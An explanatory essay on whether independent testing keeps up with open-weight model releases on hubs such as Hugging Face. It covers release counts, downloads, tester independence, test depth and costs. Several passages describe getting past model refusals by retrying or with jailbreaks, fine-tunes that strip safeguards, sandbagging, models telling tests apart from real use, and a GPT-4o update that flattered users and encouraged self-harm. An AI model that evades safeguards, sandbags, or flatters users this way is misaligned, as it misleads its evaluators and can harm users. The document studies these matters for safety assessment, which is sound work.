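# Does independent testing keep pace with open-weight model releases?

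## Open-weight models, model hubs and outside testing

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. The parameters, or weights, are numbers, usually billions of them, that together determine the model's output for a given input. During training, the developer's software repeatedly adjusts the weights using a large body of examples until the outputs are good enough to use. *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI?* (Young, 2026) describes the weights as the knowledge a model learned in training, in encoded form. Because of this encoding, nobody can tell what the model will do by reading the file of finished weights, so somebody has to test it.

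Companies, universities and hobbyists publish many open-weight models, and independent researchers test some of them. Whether testing keeps pace depends on what people publish and on what tests can find.

"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open source, counts the training data as a key element of a fully open AI model. Few developers go that far. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none came with the data recipe the definition asks for. Outsiders can therefore examine an open-weight model but usually can't check what it was trained on, for instance whether the training examples included questions from a well-known exam.

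### Access through a service and access to the weights

Most people use AI models through a developer's service. They type into a chat page, or their software sends requests through an application programming interface (API), and the weights stay on machines that the developer controls. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) orders the release options from least to most open. In the least open option, the developer keeps the model entirely to itself. The next three are use through an application, use through an API, and an API that also lets customers train the model further on their own data. The two most open options are downloadable weights and the release of weights, data and code together without restrictions on use.

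The most important step in opening up a model is making its weights downloadable. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) draws on earlier work by Kapoor and colleagues to list five properties that distinguish models released this way. More people can get the model, and they can customise it more freely and run and adapt it on their own machines. The developer can no longer withdraw the model or monitor its use.

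Until a developer publishes a model's weights, it has a good deal of control over the model. It can monitor requests for signs of abuse, put a filter in front of the model, ban a customer, repair a safeguard that someone has broken, or withdraw the model. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that publishing the weights permanently ends these options. Control is imperfect even before publication. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that customers have overridden the safeguards of hosted models through fine-tuning APIs, and that a provider sees only part of what happens downstream.

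Kimi K3, a large model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, shows how this difference affects users. According to *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026), Moonshot unveiled the model on 17 July 2026 and stopped taking new subscriptions three days later because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Moonshot also planned to publish the weights by 27 July so that other organisations could host and modify the model. Anyone unable to subscribe could then run it with a copy of the weights and a large enough machine.

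Some developers release a model in stages. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, first let vetted security partners examine its GLM-5.3 model in controlled settings, then opened broader access and an API, and published the full weights last. That account comes from Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.AI. Releasing in stages leaves time for testing before the weights are published, which can't be undone.

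### From one release to many variants

Suppose a developer trains a model called Larch, which has eight billion weights, and uploads it to a model hub, a website that hosts models for download (Hugging Face is the largest). The hub gives Larch its own repository, which holds the model's files. The developer can gate the repository so that people must request access before downloading them.

The repository can also include a model card. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* describes this as a text file that accompanies the model and should cover its intended uses, limitations, training method, datasets and evaluation results. Hugging Face's *Building a model card* says that a card is not required to publish a model. The card is the uploader's own account of the model, though the test results in it may come from someone else.

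Other people now start to work on Larch.

A hospital's software team downloads the model and continues its training on medical notes, which is called fine-tuning. This may change all eight billion numbers slightly, so the result, called a fine-tune, is a new file as large as the original. The team uploads it as Larch-Clinic.

A law student wants a version that drafts contracts but cannot afford to retrain the whole model. The student leaves Larch's weights as they are and trains a small set of additional numbers, an adapter, to add to them:

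$$W_{\text{new}} = W_{\text{base}} + \Delta W$$

The student's file is small because of how it stores $\Delta W$. A typical block of weights in a model of this size is a 4,096 by 4,096 grid, or about 16.8 million numbers. A common type of adapter, the low-rank adapter, stores the change to that grid as the product of two thin grids, say 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096. Together these hold about 131,000 numbers, less than one per cent of the original. The file is more or less small enough to email, and it is useless without Larch. *Model Merging by Output-Space Projection* (2026) describes low-rank adapters as the common way to share fine-tunes of large open-weight models.

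A hobbyist then wants one model that handles both medicine and contracts. Larch-Clinic and the student's version both started from Larch, so each weight in one matches a weight in the other, and the hobbyist can combine them directly, which is called merging. The simplest method is to average each pair of weights. Merging needs no training data and can run on modest hardware, and it produces a model that neither the hospital nor the student has seen.

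Finally, someone wants to run the merged model on a laptop. Eight billion weights take up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each, or about 4 gigabytes when rounded to 4 bits each. This rounding, called quantisation, loses some accuracy. *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026) gives an error of roughly 0.1 to 0.3 per cent per round for a procedure that repeatedly unpacked a quantised model, merged an adapter into it and quantised it again. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* suggests that uploaders put quantised copies in a separate repository and document how their performance differs from the original's.

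All of these are variants of Larch because they inherit its weights, and the model from which a variant was made is its base model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived if its maker took another model's weights and then trained, quantised or merged them, but not if the maker copied only the architecture or code. Inheritance can run through several generations. The laptop copy's base model is the merge, and Larch is a more distant ancestor. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) drew such family trees from the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. They found that model cards tend to get shorter down the generations and to rely more on templates and automatically generated text, so testers often have the least information about the variants furthest from a well-documented original.

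Uploaders can name the base model on the card, and the hub then classes the new model as a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a quantised copy. OpenCSG, another hub, uses much the same categories in its *Model Tree* documentation. These categories describe how a variant was made but not how its behaviour changed. If a different user fine-tunes Larch to stop it refusing harmful requests, the hub files the result under the same heading as the hospital's model. Uploaders often tag variants like this "uncensored" or "abliterated". In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) put the number of text models fine-tuned to remove safeguards in the thousands.

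### What a test can find

An evaluation is a systematic assessment, usually a fixed set of tasks with a score. AISI gave several models the same 70 cybersecurity tasks, with five attempts at each, and found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. Only a standard procedure supports such a comparison, because a score is meaningful only in relation to other scores. However, an evaluation covers only what its designers thought to include. Its results also apply elsewhere only if the model behaves there as it did in the test, and Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish test settings from real use.

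In red-teaming, testers act as adversaries and look for any input that makes the model misbehave, changing their approach as they learn rather than following a fixed list. In a small example from the same cybersecurity tests, DeepSeek's V4-Pro model declined some of the tasks, and the testers got past the refusals by trying a few more times. This would hardly change an average score, but it matters to anyone who was counting on the refusals. Red-teaming can uncover failures that nobody had listed beforehand, and one success proves that a failure exists. An unsuccessful search proves much less, since the next team may be more inventive. Zhang cites the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show a system to be dangerous but cannot show it to be safe.

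Both methods use only inputs and outputs, so they cannot distinguish between two causes of the same output. If Larch does badly on an evaluation of hazardous chemistry, it may lack the knowledge, or it may be performing below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Interpretability researchers study the computations between input and output. They could record the intermediate values inside Larch as it processes each question and check whether the correct answer can be recovered from them just before the model gives a wrong one. If it can, the low score is poor evidence that Larch lacks the knowledge. However, a pattern that correlates with an answer may play no part in producing it, and researchers can only establish whether it does by altering the pattern in an experiment. The field is also young, and Bengio and colleagues noted in early 2026 that interpretability had seen little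 use in production systems.

An outsider can evaluate or red-team a closed model through its API. Interpretability research generally needs the weights, which anyone can download for an open model, so doing it on a closed model requires the company's cooperation. Having the weights also allows worst-case testing, in which a tester modifies the model as an attacker would, by removing its safeguards or training it for a harmful task, and then measures what it can do. Tse and colleagues explain that without worst-case testing, ordinary input-output tests give only a lower bound on the worst behaviour someone could get out of a set of weights.

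### Releases, tests and the problem of recall

If a hub has 1,000 models and outsiders have tested 100 of them, coverage, the share of models tested, is 10 per cent. If developers add 200 models over the next month and outsiders test 10 more, the number of tested models grows by a tenth, but coverage falls to 110 out of 1,200, or about 9 per cent. Outsiders would have had to test 20 more models to keep coverage at 10 per cent.

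Real figures are harder to establish. *Spanner* (2026), a paper on tracing the ancestry of models, reports that Hugging Face listed 3,265,679 models on 23 November 2026, but that total counts the original Larch and its laptop copy as one model each. If a university laboratory evaluates the original, it has tested one repository in six, or all six to some degree, depending on how far the result applies to the other five. Someone also has to decide how independent of the developer a tester must be, and how thorough a test must be to count.

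The same comparison could be made for closed models, but it matters more for open ones because a developer cannot recall released weights when a tester finds a problem. Casper and colleagues give two examples from OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluation then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI responded by returning everyone who used the service to the previous version. It could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it has published and which had over three million downloads a month from Hugging Face when the paper appeared. A developer that keeps a model closed at first can still release the weights later.

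Hubs and developers have partial remedies. A hub can take a repository down, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier to casual misuse, though a determined person can find a copy hosted elsewhere or use one already on disk. The developer can also publish a repaired version. Suppose the makers of Larch find a serious flaw and release Larch 1.1. The hospital must then repeat its fine-tuning, and the student must check whether an adapter trained against the old weights still works with the new ones. The hobbyist has to wait for both before merging again, and the laptop copy can be replaced only after that. Each of them has to hear about the flaw and decide that the work is worth doing, and until they do, the flaw remains in their copies.

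Late test results do more harm with open-weight models than with hosted ones, because the developer of a hosted model can still apply a fix for every user at once but can't fix copies that people have downloaded. If people download Larch 100,000 times a week, a flaw that testers find after one week is in up to 100,000 downloaded copies, and one that they find after ten weeks is in up to a million.

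Open weights also help testers in ways beyond letting them look inside the model. More people can take part in testing, as Microsoft (2026) argues in an open letter supporting such models, although Bengio and colleagues add that a larger pool of testers may still miss a given flaw. Downloaded weights also don't change, so a second laboratory can repeat a test on them years later. A company can change or retire the model behind its service, and outside test results may then describe a model that no longer exists.

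## What counts as a release, and how many there are

The share of open-weight releases that are independently tested depends heavily on what counts as a release. In 2026, about 76,000 new model entries appear on Hugging Face each month, compared with two or three new major model families. Either can reasonably be called a release, so a claim that testing does or doesn't keep pace means little unless it specifies which is being counted.

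### What makes something a release

For testing, a release happens when someone publishes weights that outsiders could not download before and that may behave differently from any already public. Most cases are easy to classify. Larch is a release, and so is Larch-Clinic, because the hospital's fine-tuning may have changed how the model behaves.

The definition also determines the release date, which is the day the developer publishes the weights. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 up to ten days before it planned to publish the weights, and the unveiling does not count as an open-weight release. Z.AI first let vetted partners examine GLM-5.3, and Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, a curated index of open-weight models, gives the model's release date as 4 September 2026.

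Copies are harder to classify. If someone uploads Larch again, file for file, to their own repository, the hub's total goes up by one, but the copy isn't a release, because its weights are the same and any test of the original is also a test of the copy. Software can recognise an exact duplicate by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, although changing a single byte gives the file a different hash. A repository also holds settings, such as the template that arranges a conversation before the model processes it. If an uploader changes the settings, the model may respond differently even though its weights are the same.

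A format conversion is harder to classify. Many people run models at home with llama.cpp, a free program that needs files in the GGUF format, so somebody has to convert Larch before they can use it. Conversion need only repackage the weights, but the person doing it usually quantises them as well, which changes the numbers a little. It seems best to count conversions separately, as copies that may differ slightly from a release, and to leave open how far a test of the original applies to them.

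Whether conversions count as releases makes a real difference to the totals. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of a report that Hugging Face published in August, gives 28,531 GGUF conversions of the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models. Alibaba's Qwen team published only 54 of them. If Hugging Face includes all these conversions in its count of 151,448 Qwen variants, which is likely but not certain, they make up nearly a fifth of it. The number of repositories in GGUF format grew by 464 per cent in seven months, while the number that use transformers, a standard software library for running models, grew by 16 per cent. A good part of the hub's recent growth therefore comes from people repackaging existing models.

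Large companies do this too. NVIDIA and AMD, which both make AI chips, each published more than 200 new model repositories in the first seven months of 2026, more than any other organisation. Yet *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an article from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that AMD released no original model above 100 billion parameters in that time, though it uploaded many converted versions of very large models.

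A merge is a release under the definition, since its weights are new and nobody has seen how they behave. The hobbyist's merge is hard to file because it descends from both Larch-Clinic and the law student's version. A count of all Larch descendants includes it once, but adding the descendants of Larch-Clinic to those of the student's version counts it twice.

Double counting can also arise without merges. Constellation Research, an analyst firm, quotes Hugging Face's August report as naming Unsloth the third-largest source of variants on the hub. Unsloth is a community account that publishes quantised and ready-to-fine-tune builds of other people's models, many of them Qwen models. If a developer fine-tunes an Unsloth build of a Qwen model, the result is a variant of both, so adding the totals for "Unsloth" and "Qwen" would count it twice.

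Finally, one family can contain many releases. According to Fortune (2026), Alibaba has published more than 460 Qwen models. They include successive generations, several sizes within a generation, and versions for particular tasks. Counting models rather than families would therefore record a new Qwen generation once for every size instead of just once.

### All repositories

Hugging Face published three reports on its own hub in 2026. The spring report (Hugging Face, 2026) appeared on 17 March, the summer report on 14 August, and the fall report, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Reynolds, 2026), on 30 November.

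The summer figures give the clearest rate. The number of public model repositories rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in the first seven months of the year, which is 212 days:

$$\frac{2{,}960{,}000 - 2{,}430{,}000}{212} = 2{,}500 \text{ a day}$$

That is about 76,000 a month. Because this rate is the difference between two totals, it counts uploads minus deletions. The number of uploads must therefore be higher, by an amount that can't be calculated from the totals.

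The rate seems to have held up since. The fall report puts the hub at more than 3 million public models. *Spanner* gives a late-November total of about 3.27 million, which implies growth of roughly 2,700 models a day since the end of July.

Models are probably less than half of what people upload to the hub, which also hosts datasets and Spaces, small web applications that often demonstrate a model. *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news account of the fall report, gives about 2 million new repositories of all kinds in the first ten months of the year, or 200,000 a month. At 76,000 a month, models are roughly 38 per cent of that total. The true share is higher if the 2 million includes repositories that their owners have since deleted, because the model count excludes those.

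In July, the journalist 龙 wrote in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* that someone creates a new repository on Hugging Face every seven seconds. That would be more than 12,000 a day, compared with about 6,600 a day from the fall figure. The higher number may include private repositories, or ones that their owners soon deleted. Either way, it shouldn't be used as a count of new models.

In September 2026, about one in seven new repositories came from clients that identify themselves as AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out multi-step tasks. If September was an average month, that is roughly 29,000 repositories. Only 6,500 of them were Spaces, so most were models or datasets, in unknown proportions. The count leaves out agents that don't identify themselves and may well include uploads that people requested, so it doesn't measure how much agents publish on their own initiative.

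September is also only one month. The AI Wire reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accounted for 67.8 per cent of agent traffic on the hub in April, 6.4 per cent in May and 44.4 per cent in July. A falling share need not mean falling use, since another agent's traffic may have grown, according to the notes to Hugging Face's *agent-usage* dataset. Even so, swings this large make it risky to infer a trend from one month.

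Bulk uploads distort totals in a similar way. One person with a script can add thousands of repositories in a day, and Hugging Face's total counts each one the same as Kimi K3. When Hugging Face counted new scientific datasets for the fall report, it left out the effect of a few accounts that had each uploaded many at once.

### Variants of one family

Developers added 180 to 210 Qwen variants a day to Hugging Face through the first seven months of 2026, or about 5,500 to 6,400 a month. The report that Constellation Research quotes describes this as a fairly steady flow rather than bursts after each launch. Other figures roughly support the daily rate. The summer report gives 151,448 variants and the fall report more than 170,000, an increase of at least 18,500, or at least 150 a day over the four months from the end of July to the end of November.

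The total of 151,448 is less certain than it looks. In March, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 models derived from the same family, Qwen, and more than 200,000 when it included every model tagged "Qwen". Uploaders can add the tag without naming a base model, and the base model they name can be wrong. The larger count therefore probably includes some models that have little to do with Qwen, and the smaller one probably misses some true variants.

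Alibaba's own total of Qwen variants is higher still, at more than 300,000. CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), a China Daily article, contrasts this with the 151,448 on Hugging Face alone, which suggests that the rest are on other hubs. Some variants may be on two hubs, so the share missing from Hugging Face may be less than the half that these totals imply.

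Qwen is the largest family by this measure, but Google's and Meta's are also large. The summer report gives 82,506 variants of Google's models, and its ratio for Meta implies about 58,000. A tester following the variants of just one developer's models would face thousands of new models a month.

### Curated lists and major families

At the other extreme, some lists include only models chosen by hand or by some test of importance. *Four weeks of open weights* (2026) covers fifteen notable releases on Hugging Face in the 29 days from 16 June to 14 July 2026. They range from a 556-million-parameter speech model to a 952-billion-parameter model that handles several kinds of input. The list counts downloads only from the original repositories and keeps quantised copies separate, so it roughly follows the definition of a release given above.

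The Artifacts Hub is broader. By early September 2026, Interconnects, the newsletter that runs it, had listed 817 models from 270 organisations in 24 batches. The average batch had 34 models, and the latest had 25. If we assume a batch covers about a month, the index grows by 25 to 34 models a month.

Curators choose models they think matter, largely regardless of early downloads. The latest batch included GLM-5.3, with about 410,000 downloads, K2-Horizon-375B, with 1,200, and a model released on 5 September that nobody had yet downloaded. This helps anyone planning tests, because a curator can pick out an important model before it has many downloads. But because the choice depends on judgment, two careful curators may draw up quite different lists.

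*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) takes a similar approach but counts existing models rather than new releases. It follows about 1,500 "mainline" open language models that other developers build on, such as Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's models and Meta's Llama, or about one in 2,000 of the public models on Hugging Face. A size threshold would require less judgement. The summer report, for example, tracks 178 Chinese models above 20 billion parameters. But size is a poor guide to originality, as AMD's conversions show, and a threshold that high would exclude many small models that people use every day.

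The narrowest way to count releases is by major model family. RAND, an American research institute, counted 37 of these over 16 months, or about 2.3 a month, for its work on safety testing.

The table below compares these rates. The monthly figures are calculated from the reported numbers, using an average month of 30.4 days where a source gives days.

| Unit | Reported figure | Period | Per month | Source |
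|---|---|---|---|---|
| All new repositories (models, datasets, Spaces) | about 2 million | January–October 2026 | 200,000 | 凤凰网 |
| Public model repositories, net of deletions | 2.43 to 2.96 million | January–July 2026 | 76,000 | The AI Wire |
| Variants of one family (Qwen) | 180–210 a day | January–July 2026 | 5,500–6,400 | Constellation Research |
| Models in a curated index | 817 in 24 batches; 25 in the latest | to early September 2026 | 25–34, if batches are monthly | Interconnects |
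| Notable releases | 15 in 29 days | 16 June–14 July 2026 | 16 | *Four weeks of open weights* |
| Major model families | 37 | 16 months | 2.3 | RAND |

The highest and lowest rates differ by a factor of about 87,000. Excluding datasets and Spaces, which aren't models, the factor is still about 33,000.

If a thorough test takes one team two weeks, a team can test about two models a month. At that rate, one team would fall only slightly behind releases from the major families, and eight teams could cover the notable releases. Covering every new model repository on Hugging Face would take 38,000 teams, most of which would spend their time on models that hardly anyone uses.

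### Where the downloads go

The obvious way to narrow the count is to exclude models that hardly anyone uses. Downloads on Hugging Face are extremely concentrated. According to the summer report, 85.6 per cent of models have had fewer than 200 downloads since their release, and 1.5 per cent of repositories account for 99.2 per cent of all downloads.

The most downloaded 1.5 per cent of the hub's 2.96 million repositories amounts to about 44,000. About 380,000 others have passed 200 downloads, and about 2.5 million have not. In principle, testers could cover nearly all of the hub's downloads by testing only the top 44,000.

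Downloads are concentrated even among the most popular models. Friedman, in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, looked at the 3,000 most-downloaded models on 9 July 2026. The top ten had 24.8 per cent of the downloads in that sample, the top 100 had 53.4 per cent, and the top 500 had 79.1 per cent. The 50 most-downloaded publisher accounts receive 80.22 per cent of all Hugging Face downloads, according to *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face*.

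The spring report has a figure that doesn't fit. In March, Hugging Face wrote that about half of its models had fewer than 200 total downloads, and by summer the share was apparently 85.6 per cent. Could a flood of new, unused models explain the change? Suppose that exactly half of the 2.43 million models at the start of the year were below 200, that none of these later passed it, and that all 530,000 models added by the end of July stayed below it too. The share would then be

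$$\frac{1{,}215{,}000 + 530{,}000}{2{,}960{,}000} \approx 59\%$$

The same reasoning gives only 66 per cent even if we start from the spring report's round figure of 2 million models. A model's lifetime downloads can't fall, so the two reports must have counted different sets of models or different kinds of download, unless people deleted hundreds of thousands of well-used models between the two counts.

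The spring figure may describe a smaller dataset. The spring report takes several of its charts from *Economies of Open Intelligence*, whose dataset covers 851,000 models and runs from June 2020 to August 2025. Half of 851,000 is about 425,000, almost exactly the number of models that had passed 200 downloads according to the summer report. The match may be a coincidence, because the two counts are nearly a year apart and the same passage of the spring report describes the top 200 models as 0.01 per cent of the total, which implies 2 million models rather than 851,000. The summer figure is safer to use because it is more recent and explicitly refers to lifetime downloads, but the discrepancy is a reason to treat both figures as approximate.

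A bigger problem for testers is that downloads go mostly to small models, many of them old. The most-downloaded model in Friedman's sample, with 9.1 per cent of the total, is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small embedding model. It turns a sentence into a list of numbers so that software can search for similar sentences, but it cannot hold a conversation or write code. Thirteen of the 25 most-downloaded models date from 2022, and none was released in 2026. Among models of known size, those with fewer than 1 billion parameters account for 83 per cent of all-time downloads, and those above 100 billion account for 1 per cent.

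Weighting by downloads solves the problem of the 2.5 million little-used repositories but gives the most capable models almost no weight. A laboratory could test a few hundred old, small models and report that it had covered half of all downloads, without testing any model that could help someone write malicious software. Likes, which users give to models they want to recommend or find again, have the opposite bias. Qwen3.8-27B, released in August 2026, gathered nearly 19,000 likes in under three months, while all-MiniLM-L6-v2 had 5,156 by the time of the summer report. Only one model was in both the top 25 by downloads and the top 25 by likes.

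It probably makes sense for testers to use both kinds of count. They can use a curated list to decide which new models need thorough tests, and downloads within each type and size of model to decide which variants to examine next. Neither count will identify a little-used variant that somebody made for a harmful purpose.

### What download counts leave out

A download is a request for files, and software makes many of these requests. The summer report gives all-MiniLM-L6-v2 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, or more than 7 million a day. There are probably not 7 million people a day deciding to use it. Programmers often set up systems that test their code automatically after every change, and such a system may download the model again each time. According to the spring report, automated systems inflate the counts for small models. AI World, which publishes analyses of Hugging Face data,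 adds that the public figures include repeated downloads by the same user, some made deliberately to push a model up the rankings.

Download counts can also err in the other direction, by understating the use of large models. A reader of Interconnects objected that when a cloud company downloads a large model once and serves it to customers, that one download may represent far more use than thousands of hobbyists trying a small model. The reply was that downloads are imperfect but among the best measures available. Models above 100 billion parameters account for 1 per cent of downloads, but few people can run them on their own machines, so their share of actual use could be many times larger.

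The public totals don't count copies that people make after downloading. A company may download Larch once and install it on a thousand laptops, or a user may put the file on another website as a mirror. The totals also exclude private repositories, and 龙 reports that half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, use Hugging Face to deploy private or open models of their own. Larch-Clinic might well be private if the hospital worried about its medical notes. Outsiders couldn't test it then, but they couldn't download it either.

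Download totals from different datasets may not be comparable. *Economies of Open Intelligence* covers 2.2 billion downloads across 851,000 models over more than five years, while the summer report gives 1.55 billion for one embedding model in seven months. Downloads have certainly grown, but the two sources probably also count different things, so a growth rate calculated from them would mean very little.

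The last gap is releases on other hubs, and it is probably the largest gap for Chinese models. Hugging Face recorded about 2.045 billion Qwen downloads in 2026, and Alibaba claims more than 3 billion across all platforms, including ModelScope, a Chinese hub. The share of downloads outside Hugging Face depends on what period Alibaba's figure covers. China Daily describes it as a cumulative total, while Fortune says it covers the past six months. Testers who sample only from Hugging Face will miss any variant uploaded only to ModelScope.

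## What counts as independent scrutiny

Tests need sorting as much as releases do, because they differ in independence and depth. Independence is how little control the developer has over what testers examine and publish, and depth is how far testers go to find the worst the model can do. A university group that gives a new model a hundred multiple-choice questions and a company that spends a million dollars trying to train it for harm have both tested it, but treating those tests as equivalent would make any figure for coverage nearly meaningless.

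### Independence from the developer

Testing is least independent when the developer tests its own model. The developer knows the training data and can start before anyone else has the weights, but it also picks the tests and decides which results to publish.

In an outside review, the developer still runs the tests, and outsiders read its methods and results and recommend changes. They can catch a badly designed experiment, but they can't assess a result the developer never showed them.

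In a commissioned test, outsiders run their own tests at the developer's invitation, usually before release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the company's terms. Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves their publications. It offers to pay them regardless of what they find, though some decline payment. The developer largely decides whether to commission a test. OpenAI's safety framework, for example, provides for outside evaluation only if the company decides that a deployment warrants it, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

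Terms vary at other companies, according to a November 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that publishes an index of AI companies' safety practices. The longest continuous access that any outside tester had before release was two to three weeks at OpenAI, three to five at Google DeepMind and more than five at xAI. Google DeepMind did not name its testers and wrote up their findings itself. The institute records no external testing for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba, all of which have published open-weight models. Z.AI had worked with an academy under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and let evaluators publish without its approval once the model was out. Testers with little time may draw out only part of what a model can do, as *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) argues, but longer access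 may delay the release.

A competitor can test an open-weight model and publish the results without the developer's permission, but it has a commercial interest in the outcome. An unaffiliated tester, such as a university or a government institute, does not need the developer's approval either, and it has no rival product to sell. Once the weights are public, a commissioned tester's main advantages over an uncommissioned one are an earlier start and information about the training.

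### Depth of the test

The shallowest common test is a capability score on a fixed set of tasks. A high score shows that the model can do those tasks, but a low one may only mean that the tester prompted it poorly or that the model refused. Small differences between scores often mean little. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks (standard test sets), 29 of which barely separated the leading models because their scores were so close. It also cites a review of 445 benchmark papers, of which only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

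In a refusal test, the tester sends a model harmful requests and counts how many it declines. This helps predict what a casual user will get but is a poor guide to the capabilities in the weights. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on long-form questions about biological threats. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After they trained it to stop refusing and to do better at biology, it scored above human experts.

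An adaptive attack is red-teaming aimed at a model's safeguards. Results for Apertus 1.5, a pair of Swiss models, suggest how much persistence can matter. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the smaller model complied with 1.3 per cent of direct harmful requests, but with 31.5 per cent when testers used jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past refusals. These jailbreaks came from a fixed list, so someone who adapted them to Apertus would probably succeed more often. As Ulurmak and Kurban note, a success rate also depends on how many attempts testers make and who judges the replies. It is hard to interpret without knowing both. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a competition that found more than 60,000 ways past the guardrails of 19 commercial AI systems, so one team's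 failure to find any is weak evidence that none exist.

In worst-case testing, testers remove the model's refusals and, in the fuller form, also train it for the harmful task. This gives the best available evidence of what an attacker could do with the weights, and the results may apply to variants that nobody has made yet. But OpenAI calls its own results for gpt-oss probable lower bounds, because better tools or prompting might reveal greater capabilities.

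Studying a model's internals can help explain a failure, whereas benchmarks, as Xu and colleagues put it, show only how often failures happen. It also takes work specific to each model. One probe, a small program that reads a model's intermediate values, could detect false statements in Llama-3.1-8B. It failed at first on the Apertus model of the same size, because values inside Apertus grew about a hundredfold towards the deeper layers. After corrections, the probe scored 0.90, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Whether this kind of research belongs at the deep end of the scale of scrutiny depends on its subject. Another Apertus study looked at how the model represents Galician and Afrikaans, which has no obvious bearing on whether it is dangerous.

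### What testing costs

Capability scores are cheap enough to produce in bulk. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests models on tasks with many steps, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts by nine models at nine benchmarks. If every model took every benchmark, the average cost was

$$\frac{\$40{,}000}{9 \times 9} \approx \$494$$

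for each model on each benchmark, or about $1.84 an attempt. The spread around this average is wide. One run of a frontier model on GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, can cost $2,829, and another project found that the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold between set-ups. Refusal prompts need only one reply each, so a set of 500 should cost well under $1,000 even at $1.84 apiece.

Adaptive attacks cost more because they take skilled people days or weeks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) loosely estimates that an outside audit lasting from several weeks to a few months costs $300,000 to $600,000, and a deeper one $1 million or more. These audits cover a company's safety and security practices, so attacking a single model could cost much less.

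For worst-case testing, Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They do not report what OpenAI spent. The lighter form costs much less, since the Apertus team made copies with the safeguards removed for every version it considered releasing. Interpretability research has no standard price, and much of the cost is researchers' time.

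The table below gives rough estimates of monthly testing costs, based on two of these prices and the release counts for 2026. The estimates assume one test for each family, release or repository, at $500 for a benchmark and $1 million for full worst-case testing.

| Releases counted | Number a month | One benchmark | Full worst-case testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major model families | 2.3 | $1,150 | $2.3 million |
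| Notable releases | 16 | $8,000 | $16 million |
| New model repositories | 76,000 | $38 million | $76 billion |

Most repositories hold small models that would cost far less to test, so the bottom row is too high, perhaps by a lot. Even so, a single well-funded institute could afford to run a benchmark on every notable release, but full worst-case testing of the same models would cost nearly $200 million a year.

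### The outside review of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI trained copies of it to be as capable as possible in biology and in cyberattacks, then measured how capable they were. It asked outsiders to review this work rather than repeat it, saying that few organisations other than the major AI laboratories have the necessary infrastructure and expertise.

OpenAI's model card lists the reviewers as METR and SecureBio, two non-profits that evaluate AI models, and the researcher Daniel Kang. They read an early draft of the paper and details of the training data, saw results from an earlier OpenAI model that had been through the same treatment, and had an hour to question the authors. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as urgent.

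METR (2025) published its own account of the review, which OpenAI had limited to changes it could make within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. The review still improved the experiment. METR had asked for checks on ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can troubleshoot laboratory procedures. An earlier version of the test had overstated performance, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected one. The correction mattered because an earlier OpenAI model, o3, had already beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests.

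METR also asked what results would make a model count as highly capable, and therefore dangerous. OpenAI replied that it had registered thresholds for biology and chemistry internally in advance, but it did not share them. Outsiders could therefore examine how OpenAI had run the experiment but not the thresholds. OpenAI also had to approve METR's account and asked it to remove a reference to differences between the draft and the final paper. METR did so and says its conclusions did not change.

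Besides reviewing, SecureBio ran its own biology tests and manual red-teaming on the specially trained model, and found it generally more capable than DeepSeek's R1-0528 but less reliable than o3. gpt-oss therefore received a commissioned test of its worst-case capabilities in biology, but for cybersecurity OpenAI describes only the review.

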